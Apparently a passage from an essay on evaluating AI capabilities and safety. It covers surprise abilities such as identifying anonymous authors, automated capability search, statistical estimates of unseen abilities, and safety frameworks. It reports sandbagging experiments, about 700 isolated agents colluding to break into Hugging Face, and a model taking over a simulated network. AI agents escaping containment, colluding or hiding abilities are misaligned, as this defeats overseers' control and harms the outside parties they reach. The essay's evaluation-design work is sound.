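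A reader of Piper's article suggested instead that Opus 4.7 might have learned that she plays this guessing game, and so guessed her name too readily. Some of her results fit that explanation. When she tried messages written by a friend with little public writing, the model sometimes named Piper. But it also named other people who knew the friend, and Piper thinks that friends pick up one another's habits of style. Other writers' results count against the reader's explanation. The blogger Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, repeated the test successfully in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that the columnist Megan McArdle was identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel.

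These anecdotes come from people who had a striking result to report, and none includes a success rate. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in a larger experiment, reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They removed links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities, then gave AI agents a summary of each profile. The agents searched the web, using facts such as career history as well as writing, and correctly named 226 users and misidentified 25. Piper, by contrast, had told the model not to search.

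Each Hacker News profile cost $1 to $4 to process, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work. They point out that the models use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, so the main change is the cost. A benchmark that compared only the accuracy of models and people might give the same score to an investigator who can identify one person in an afternoon and a system that can process a thousand profiles for at most $4,000.

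A third example is finding where a photograph was taken. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography that Gwern still updates, lists several reports from 2025. In one of them, according to its title, OpenAI's o3 beat a master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street scenes. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also cites research in which image models outperformed professional players.

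### Do the theories have a place for them?

The theories in earlier sections can account for parts of these abilities. The table gives the nearest entry in each framework.

| Ability | ARC-AGI | CHC-based AGI score | ADeLe scales | Google DeepMind's faculties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a person's attributes from posts | None, because the tests exclude language | Reading, common sense, reasoning | Comprehension, social knowledge, logical reasoning | Social cognition, reasoning |
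| Recognising an author | None | Reading, general knowledge | Comprehension, knowledge of the humanities | Perception, memory |
| Locating a photograph | None, because the tests exclude familiar images | Visual processing, general knowledge | Little coverage of images | Perception, memory |

Locating a photograph may require only vision and knowledge, which are already on the CHC list, but nobody used the list to predict that models would be good at it. It is more useful to know whether models' scores on the listed abilities predict how well they do tasks that combine those abilities. Piper's experiment suggests that they might not. Given the same 125 words, Claude correctly named Piper as the writer, while ChatGPT named Matthew Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, although all three models could read the passage perfectly well. One writer's drafts are too small a sample to settle the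 question, but an evaluator could do so by testing a few dozen models on unpublished work by several hundred writers and checking whether reading and knowledge scores predict the results.

### Letting one model test another

People found these abilities more or less by accident. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, wanted to make the process systematic. In their method, one language model, called the scientist, writes tasks for another, called the subject. The same model can play both roles. Each round works as follows:

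1. **Draw on the archive.** The archive begins with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. The scientist receives a random selection of the tasks collected so far.
2. **Write a task family.** The scientist writes a program containing instructions, several versions of the task and a scoring rule. It corrects errors in the program and adjusts the difficulty to the subject's results.
3. **Filter for novelty.** Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the new one if it overlaps too much with them.
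4. **Test the subject.** The subject attempts the task several times, writing out its reasoning. A program marks answers that have a single correct form, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. **Store the result.** The archive records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter. Software grouped them into 25 clusters, covering subjects such as puzzles, programming, law and creative writing. Each task cost about ten cents.

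GPT-4o surprisingly solved a logic riddle with 17 clues, a new variant of a well-known puzzle about who lives in which house. Lu and colleagues could not find this version online. Its failures were often on easier tasks. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but did not replace "dog". When asked to build a cipher from a list of colour words, it used animals instead.

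Lu and colleagues also asked people to check a sample of the tasks, and the raters considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. Agreement between the automatic judge and human markers was 0.86 on the F1 score, which combines the share of answers passed by the judge that people also passed with the share of answers passed by people that the judge also passed. The judge passed slightly too many answers, and it agreed with people least on the very difficult tasks. This is a problem because an unexpected ability is most likely to show up on a task that people find very hard.

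In one published success, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view shows a square with sides of 4 units and a triangle 3 units high on top, so the object should be 7 units high, but the side view gives its total height as 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid that was both 3 and 5 units high, and the answer appears in the paper as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. A person needs to read the task and the answer before anyone reports an ability found in this way.

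### What the scientist model can reach

The number of tasks depends heavily on which model writes them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the search produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. They included more unusual ones, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. GPT-4o's abilities had not changed, so the first search had clearly left much unexplored.

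Neither search could have discovered what Piper found. To test whether a model recognises an author, the scientist needs a passage that the subject has never seen, written by a real person whose name the scientist knows, and a language model cannot invent one. The search also used only single exchanges in text, so it could not test abilities that involve photographs, web searches or long projects. Most of what it did find belongs to familiar categories. A riddle with 17 clues, for example, is a new task, but solving riddles is already a named ability.

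*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to creating new models, with the tasks and models changing together. A large model keeps writing harder or more varied tasks, while software merges the weights of existing small models, adds random changes and keeps the resulting models that solve tasks the others can't. The researchers measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight evolved models covered about 3 percentage points more than GPT-4o on average, but GPT-4o had only one attempt at each question. The groups covered about 2 points more on average than a single ordinary model of the same size given eight attempts.

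When no model can solve a task, the method replaces it with the task it came from. This makes sense for breeding models, since a task that every model fails doesn't help decide which ones to keep. An auditor should store those tasks instead. If every current model fails a valid task and next year's model passes it, the auditor has found a new ability with little extra work.

### Estimating what is still unseen

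After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty filter, so the search was far from exhausted. Ecologists collecting insects face the same problem, and they estimate how many species remain to be found using the number caught only once or twice.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 probes and finds 120 kinds of ability, of which 40 turned up once and 20 turned up twice. Let p_i be the chance that a single probe reveals kind i. The chance that kind i is still unseen after N probes is (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected number of new kinds in the next probe is

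U = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^N

Nobody knows the values of p_i. But the chance that kind i has turned up exactly once is N · p_i · (1 − p_i)^(N−1), so the expected number of kinds seen once, f₁, is

E[f₁] = N · Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^(N−1)

Divided by N, this is almost the same sum as U. The only difference is one factor of (1 − p_i), which hardly matters when N is large. The result is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

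U ≈ f₁ / N = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

About 4% of further probes should therefore reveal something new. We can see why by picking one of the 1,000 probes at random and pretending it came last. It would have revealed something new only if its kind appeared nowhere else, which is true of 40 of the 1,000. The estimate is rough because the counts are small, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 6%.

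A second estimate, from the statistician Anne Chao, concerns the total number of kinds. If kind i turns up λ_i times on average, and the number of appearances follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are

f₀ = Σ e^(−λ_i), f₁ = Σ λ_i · e^(−λ_i), f₂ = Σ λ_i² · e^(−λ_i) / 2

A standard inequality, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then gives f₁² ≤ f₀ · 2f₂, and rearranging it gives

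f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2 · f₂) = 40² / (2 · 20) = 40

At least 40 kinds of ability are probably still unseen, for a total of about 160 or more. This minimum matches the true total only if every kind is equally likely to turn up. Abilities surely differ in how often they appear, so the true total is likely higher, but the formula does not show by how much.

### How far ahead the forecast works

An evaluator might prefer to know how many new kinds a longer search would find. In the 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked this about butterflies after two years of trapping in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the formula that Good and Toulmin later published. If the new search is t times as long as the first, the expected number of new species is

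f₁ · t − f₂ · t² + f₃ · t³ − …

For another two years in Malaya, t is 1, and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. For 100 more probes in the invented example, t is 0.1, and the first two terms give 4 − 0.2, or about four new kinds.

The formula becomes unreliable when t is greater than 1, because the powers of t grow quickly and small chance variations in the counts swamp the estimate. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that a smoothed version can extrapolate further, up to a multiple of the original sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size. They also proved that no method can do much better without extra assumptions. Increasing the number of probes from a thousand to a million therefore only doubles that multiple.

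Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, examines what an extra assumption can buy. If the chances of the rarest kinds follow a power law, meaning that there are always many more kinds that are rarer still, the number of new kinds is roughly

S · [(1 + t)^α − 1], with α = f₁ / S

where S is the number of kinds already seen. In the example, α is 40/120, or one third, and 9,000 more probes would reveal about 139 new kinds. The total would then be 259 and still rising, compared with Chao's minimum of 160. The invented counts fit a power law only loosely, since it would predict about 13 kinds seen twice instead of 20. But for 100 more probes it gives almost the same answer as Good and Toulmin's formula, so a short extension of the search would not tell the evaluator which long-range forecast to believe.

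Eriksson also distinguishes how much there is to discover from how much a particular search will discover, two questions that people often confuse. The second is usually more practical for an evaluator with a fixed budget, and it can be answered more reliably.

### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these methods to language models. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each one appeared. Then they used the smoothed formula to estimate how many more theorems would appear in a search 100 times as long.

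| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had a higher estimated total because more of its theorems appeared only rarely. Li and colleagues say they would expect GPT-4o to have the higher total because it was trained on more text.

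To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. The totals in the table, however, extrapolate by a factor of 100, where the guarantees from Orlitsky and colleagues are no longer useful. Li and colleagues observe that the estimates level off at a factor of about 80. But the smoothed formula uses only the first few counts, and its weights approach fixed values as the factor grows, so the estimates would level off even if the model had thousands of theorems left. The leveling off is therefore weaker support for the totals than it seems.

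Some of the estimated totals contradict each other. When Li and colleagues broadened their count of theorems to include lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, DeepSeek-V3's estimated total fell from 241 to 203, although it should have been at least as high as before. In a similar count of diseases, Mistral 7B's estimated total was 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for diseases of any kind. Errors of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two models.

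The low figures for Claude and DeepSeek are also hard to accept as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is very unlikely to have known only a sixth as many theorems as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. More probably, it kept giving the same famous examples in reply to the same prompt. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in response to one prompt, so a model that repeats its answers will appear to know few. An evaluator could check by giving the model the name of each theorem in a database and asking it to state the theorem. Even that would measure only part of what mathematicians mean by knowing a theorem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

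### Where the estimates fail

An ability that the search can never reveal has a p_i of zero and adds nothing to the counts, so neither the 4% nor the 160 includes it. If all 1,000 probes are short written questions, the estimate covers only abilities that such questions can reveal. An evaluator can run probes until almost nothing new appears and still not know how well the model recognises authors or navigates a computer network.

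The result also depends on how the evaluator sorts abilities into kinds. If a colleague reclassifies 30 of the 40 abilities seen once as variants of common ones, only ten remain and the estimate falls from 4% to 1%, even though the model's answers haven't changed. In Lu and colleagues' search, anyone who counts clusters will probably conclude that GPT-4o has few abilities left to find, while anyone who counts task families will see new ones in every fifth proposal. An evaluator should fix the scheme before looking at the results, and also report the estimate under a finer and a coarser scheme.

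The formulas assume that probes are independent, but automated searches break this assumption by design, because the scientist model is given earlier tasks and is meant to avoid repeating them. The 20% novelty rate is therefore not a Good-Turing estimate. To get one, an evaluator would need to run separate probes chosen without reference to the archive and record every repeat. Abilities may also appear in groups. Eriksson imagines animals that all live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. Similarly, a search without a programming tool might miss dozens of abilities that would all appear once the tool was switched on.

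Finally, the estimates count every kind of ability equally. Of the 40 abilities seen once, 39 might concern rhymes and card games and one might concern designing a pathogen. Dangerous abilities may also rarely show up in a general search. If one probe in 10,000 would reveal an ability, a search with 1,000 probes has a 90% chance of missing it. An evaluator worried about a particular danger should test for it directly and use the open-ended search for dangers nobody has listed.

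### Other places to look

Evaluators have several other ways to find surprising abilities, and each reaches different ones.

| Source | What it can reach | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks written by a model | Thousands of short tasks in many subjects | Tasks that need facts the model can't supply or check | About ten cents a task, plus human checking |
| Tasks written by a crowd | Specialist, local and cultural knowledge | Long projects, and anything no contributor thinks of | Many people's time |
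| Probing by experts | Private material with a known answer | Fields the expert doesn't work in | Little money, but someone must repeat the result |
| Records of real use | Long tasks, tools and uses no designer expected | Things users rarely ask for | Access to the records, and users' privacy |
| Study of the model's internals | Knowledge or methods that never appear in answers | Patterns that researchers can't interpret | Access to the model and specialist work |

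The best-known crowd-written collection is BIG-bench from 2022, with 204 tasks by about 450 authors. A group that large will think of tasks that one team would not, but the tasks stay the same while models change, and developers may train on them once they are public.

The clearest recent surprise came from an expert testing a model herself. Piper's test took an unpublished draft and a few minutes, and she could compare the result with earlier models' failures. Experts have an advantage over any automated search because they own material that has never been online and know the right answer. However, their results are likely to be reported selectively, since a writer whom Claude fails to recognise has little reason to publish an article about it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, has the same limitation. An evaluator could reduce the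 problem by asking a hundred experts in advance to submit one private test each, and publishing every result.

Records of real use show what people do with a model when nobody has told them what to try, and they include cases where AI agents surprised their developers. But a conversation rarely shows whether the answer was correct, and releasing the records exposes users. Anthropic published 125 interviews in which scientists described how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues used their AI agents to try to identify 33 of these scientists and believe they correctly identified nine. Because AI agents can identify people from ordinary text, it is now riskier to share records that might reveal other abilities.

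Studying a model's internals could in principle reveal an ability that no prompt has brought out. In a 2024 study mentioned by Li and colleagues, Gottesman and Geva predicted how much a model knows about a subject from its internal activity, before it had produced any text. The researchers still had to choose the subject. A method that scanned a model for abilities nobody had named would need a way to recognise them.

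An evaluator who uses two sources can learn something from how far their results overlap. Suppose the 1,000 probes found 120 kinds of ability, and a panel of experts working separately found 60, of which 30 were already on the first list. The probes found half of what the panel found. If the two searches were independent, the probes would also have found about half of everything, so the total would be

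120 × 60 / 30 = 240

That is well above Chao's minimum of 160, because the panel can reach abilities that the probes cannot. Two language models would be a poor pair because they learn from much of the same text and are likely to overlook the same things, which increases the overlap between their finds and makes the estimated total too small. Experts and an automated search should make more independent mistakes. If most of the panel's 30 additional finds involve photographs, private documents or tools, the evaluator also knows what to add to the next set of probes. Planting a few abilities of those types would then show whether the change had worked.

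## What a safety assessment may conclude

If a system breaks into a test network without help, a safety assessor can conclude that it has this dangerous ability, whatever theory the test's designers held. If it fails, the assessor knows only that it failed that test. A test's blind spots therefore matter most when the assessor wants to argue that a system lacks a dangerous ability, because a test that cannot detect the ability gives the same result whether or not the system has it.

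Developers rely on tests that find no dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling severe risks, that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. In a similar document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wants developers to argue that their models won't carry out sabotage that leads to a global catastrophe. It expects early versions of that argument to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

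### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before testing, an assessor puts the chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability at 10%, and that the test never gives a false alarm. Let p be this prior probability and s the test's sensitivity. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

P(ability | clean result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Among 1,000 such models, 100 have the dangerous ability. A test with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them and passes the other 10, along with the 900 models that lack the ability. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 have the ability, or 1.1%. With 50% sensitivity, 50 of the 950 models that pass have it, or 5.3%. With zero sensitivity, the share stays at 10%, so the assessor learns nothing from a pass.

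| Sensitivity | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

The same test can become less reassuring as models get stronger. When models were weak, a 1% prior probability that a model was dangerous might have been reasonable, and a clean result on a test that catches half of dangerous systems left little to worry about. If the prior for a stronger model is 50%, the same result leaves a one-in-three chance that it is dangerous.

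False alarms hardly affect this calculation. If the test with 90% sensitivity also wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless models, the chance of danger after a clean result would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%. But only half of the flagged models would have the ability, so false alarms matter much more when the aim is to show that an ability is present.

Running more tests helps if they miss different systems. Two independent tests with 50% sensitivity together catch 75% of dangerous systems, which lowers the chance of danger after a clean result from 5.3% to 2.7%. If both miss the same systems, it stays at 5.3%. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a dangerous system's ability takes a form none of the tests can detect, such as cooperation among several copies of a model. Even if the tests catch everything else, their overall sensitivity is 80%, and a clean result leaves a 2.2% chance of danger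 that more tests of the same kind can't lower.

The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of sensitivity, which assessors seldom have. If a battery detects all of 30 planted abilities, the upper limit on its miss rate is 9.5%, and at that rate a negative result would lower a prior of 10% to about 1%. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the probability after a negative result could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

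A test's sensitivity, if measured on cooperative models, would not apply to a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly to hide an ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on harmless ones. Those models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this unprompted.

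### How safety frameworks choose what to test

Safety frameworks start with harms and identify what a system would have to do to cause them. None of the three main examples starts with a theory of intelligence. Two are the company documents above, and the third is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Developers can sign it to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess.

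| Framework | Risks always assessed | Requirement for other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | State the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Study some risks as "Research Categories" and review the list periodically |
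| EU code (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Compile and analyse a wider list of risks for each model |

The companies define their thresholds by what someone could accomplish with the model. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, for example, if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It doesn't matter whether the model reasons out the chemistry or remembers it from training, because a poisoner could use either equally well. Chollet's definition of intelligence, by contrast, gives little weight to remembered chemistry.

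Harm lists also avoid the problem of averaging. If a model is excellent at biology but cannot process audio, its lack of audio ability does not lower its separate result for biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise treated pandemic and cyberwarfare AI as milestones separate from their AGI score.

The test conditions are also more generous than ARC's. OpenAI aims to test what an attacker could get out of a model, so it uses the highest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the model's weights, it should also test what further training can add. Even then, it treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. An official ARC score measures a model under fixed conditions, where its performance may be far from its best.

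### The blind spots of a harm list

A list of harms also rests on a theory. For each harm, the developers write a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause it. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. An AI system could also help a terrorist group in other ways, for instance by recruiting a biologist or raising money, and questions about laboratory work would not measure that help. The assessor therefore has to check the threat model for gaps as carefully as they would check a theory of intelligence.

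The rules for choosing which harms to track can also exclude abilities. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is the most awkward one, because a dangerous ability that nobody has built a good test for cannot join the list of those OpenAI must test before every major release. The requirement is partly sensible, since a company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure. OpenAI puts some of these untested abilities in its Research Categories, where it commits to developing threat models and better tests for them. Examples include a model's ability to work for long periods without human direction, to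 copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine safeguards.

The frameworks also differ in which risks they list. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, while signatories of the EU code must always assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI and the EU code both include cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about them. An assessor who used only one list would leave out a risk that other experts consider severe. These differences don't prove that any list is wrong, because companies can handle a risk under other policies.

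Some harms fall below every severity threshold when each case is considered separately. Lermen and colleagues built agents to identify anonymous forum users at a cost of a few dollars per person. Such identification would matter a great deal to a dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner, but it fits none of OpenAI's three tracked categories.

### What developers must do about unlisted risks

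The EU code has the most explicit process for finding other risks. Developers must list risks that could arise from their model, analyse each one, and decide which are systemic, meaning roughly that they could cause large-scale harm. They must consider serious accidents, near misses, information about similar models and warnings from the EU's AI Office.

These sources are most useful for finding dangers that have already appeared somewhere. If a developer's model is the first to have an ability, the developer won't find that ability in a database of past incidents. However, the code also requires developers to consider relevant information about the model itself, which could include the results of an open-ended search for unexpected abilities.

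The code also requires developers to run lighter tests at points they have defined in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. If those tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident give cause for concern, developers must widen or deepen the assessment. They must also review the whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if a model's capabilities have changed materially.

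Anthropic's policy leaves more to judgment and does not prescribe a search for unlisted risks. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that explains how it chose the catastrophic risks it assessed, so outsiders can criticise the choice. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request an outside review.

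Anthropic has a good reason for this flexibility. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks". It now wants developers to make a strong argument for safety using the best evidence available at the time. Anthropic acknowledges the disadvantage that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications on the faults of benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks are currently unsuited to being the only or even the main source of the assurances that policymakers want. Because they selected papers that criticise benchmarks, their review shows how many kinds of fault exist but not how common each one is.

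It is hard to list every danger in advance. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually produced several megabytes of text from its training data, some of it sensitive. A tester could have "leaking private data" on a list of harms and still never think to try that request.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Three cases from 2026 help test the claim that theory-led measurement misses danger. In each, we need to know whether the problem was a missing theory, poor elicitation or a failure to contain the system.

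Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, to find and exploit software flaws. According to the company, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps.

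Benchmarks built on a theory of intelligence would have given an assessor little warning of models' hacking ability. Opus 4.6 scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, although it could get halfway through this attack. The AGI score based on CHC theory includes no points for programming or hacking.

The Institute's test detected the ability because the test was designed around the harm. It had been hard to predict how strong the ability would become, since Anthropic had not aimed for it. An assessor who tested only deliberately trained skills would have missed it.

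An assessor could easily have missed this result by making too few attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, a model will fail three attempts in a row about 34% of the time, but ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Counting completed steps also helps. Opus 4.6's 16 completed steps were a useful warning that a test crediting only complete attacks would not have recorded.

The network was a simulation, so the result did not depend on containment and does not show how often the model would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

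### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

This was mainly a failure of containment. The agents reached each other and an outside company, and they should not have been able to reach either. They did more than the testers wanted, so poor elicitation wasn't the problem. There is also no sign that a low score had reassured anyone. OpenAI was testing the agents for cyber ability, so it knew they might have some.

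The case does reveal a gap in what evaluators measure. Testing one agent at a time cannot show what hundreds of them will do together, however good the questions are. Neither Anthropic's four thresholds nor OpenAI's three tracked categories include cooperation among copies of a model. The closest is OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards, which mentions a model colluding with the models that oversee it. Eriksson and colleagues had already reported the criticism that audits often leave out risks from several AI systems acting together.

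Evaluators could test for this by giving the same task to one, ten and a hundred copies, with and without a way to communicate. They would have to allow for the fact that more copies means more chances to succeed. If each copy succeeds with probability q and they work independently, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each copy has a 1% chance of succeeding independently, at least one of 100 copies will succeed 63% of the time. A group with that success rate may therefore not be cooperating at all. If the group succeeds 95% of the time when the copies can communicate and 63% when they can't, communication has probably helped.

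Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during evaluations. An assessor who tries hard to bring out dangerous abilities therefore needs stronger containment than one who runs ordinary benchmarks.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests did detect the danger in Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said in August that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level.

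An assessor doesn't need a theory of intelligence to apply either of the two definitions of Critical in OpenAI's framework. Under the first, a model qualifies if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems. Under the second, it qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

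Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, so a benchmark built on a theory of intelligence would not have made it look weak. But an assessor can't tell from a high score on puzzle games whether a model can attack a power company, so OpenAI needed the cyber tests to find that out.

The company also took precautions because it could not rule out the ability. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and Free Press Journal reports that it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Such caution is right when failing to find an ability in tests is no longer convincing evidence that the model lacks it.

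A good test can detect a dangerous ability, but the developer must also have decided how to respond. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in August.

The cases only partly support the claim about theory-led measurement. ARC and the CHC-based score would not have revealed Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but direct tests did, and the main failure in the Hugging Face case was containment. We also know about each case only because somebody noticed the ability, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often every test misses one.

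### A procedure for the assessor

An assessor who wants to argue that a dangerous ability is absent could require the following:

1. **A specific claim.** The developer names the ability, the level that would be dangerous, and the tools, number of copies and amount of computation covered. "The model is safe" is too vague to test.
2. **A table of coverage.** The assessor lists the abilities that could lead to the harm, using incidents and expert advice as well as the developer's threat model. Each entry shows which tests cover the ability and under what conditions. Empty entries stay in the published table.
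3. **Strong elicitation.** The testers use the best harness they can find, several kinds of prompt and enough attempts to catch an ability that succeeds only some of the time. They report how performance changes with more computation.
4. **A measured sensitivity.** Another team plants abilities related to the harm, and the assessor reports how many the tests detect. Models that are already known to have the ability provide a further check.
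5. **An open-ended search.** People who did not design the tests look for unexpected abilities, with a fixed budget and access to the tools that users will have.
6. **Tests of groups.** If customers or the developer will run many copies together, the assessor tests many copies together.
7. **Containment.** Before anyone starts, a separate team tries to break out of the test environment and to send messages between agents that should be isolated.

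Benchmarks built on one theory of intelligence can still help assessors decide when to repeat direct tests. For example, an unexpected rise in an ARC score might indicate that a model has become better at unfamiliar tasks, which would be a reason to retest it. Assessors still need the direct tests when the score is low.

The assessor also has to decide how sensitive the tests should be. If r is the highest acceptable chance that the ability is present after a clean result, the miss rate must satisfy

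1 − s ≤ r(1 − p) / [p(1 − r)]

If a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that chance must be at most 1% after it passes, the tests can miss at most 9.1% of dangerous systems. An assessor could show this with 95% confidence by planting 32 abilities and finding them all. If the initial chance is 50%, the tests can miss at most 1.0%, and the assessor would need to plant about 300 abilities and find them all.

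Choosing the prior requires judgment. One starting point is the EU code, which requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If a developer expects that to happen within months, a prior of 1% for its next model is hard to defend. The assessor should report the result for several priors so that readers can see how much it depends on the choice.

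OpenAI says it invests in tests with high precision and high recall (another name for sensitivity), but the main text of its safety framework sets no minimum for either. Its advisory group may also conclude that a model is below a threshold because its scores on automated tests, which measure only proxies for the danger, stayed below levels chosen in advance. Unless the sensitivity of those tests has been measured, an outsider can't tell how reliable that conclusion is.

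A useful report would include a statement like: "We found no sign that this model can take over a company network without help. Our tests detected all 30 planted cyber abilities. We tested single agents with up to 24 hours of computation, but did not test groups of agents." Someone deciding whether to let a customer run 500 agents at once would see that the assessment does not cover that use.

### Margins and reasons to test again

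A model that is just below a dangerous level today may cross it when users find a better prompt or harness. Anthropic's original policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because evaluators could not predict how large it should be.

In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that the evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. Some other evaluations did not use basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had seriously understated the models' abilities.

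An assessor still needs at least a rough safety margin. Suppose a developer's best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 7 hours, and the assessor considers 40-hour tasks dangerous. The assessment must cover the developer's models for six months. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. If better tools usually double it again, the total factor is about 5.7. That would raise 7 hours to about 40, leaving the developer no margin.

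Both growth rates in this example are invented, and real estimates would be uncertain. The assessor should publish its estimates and later compare them with the actual rates. If models regularly improve faster than expected, the next margin should be wider.

Several events should lead the assessor to widen the tests before the six months are over:

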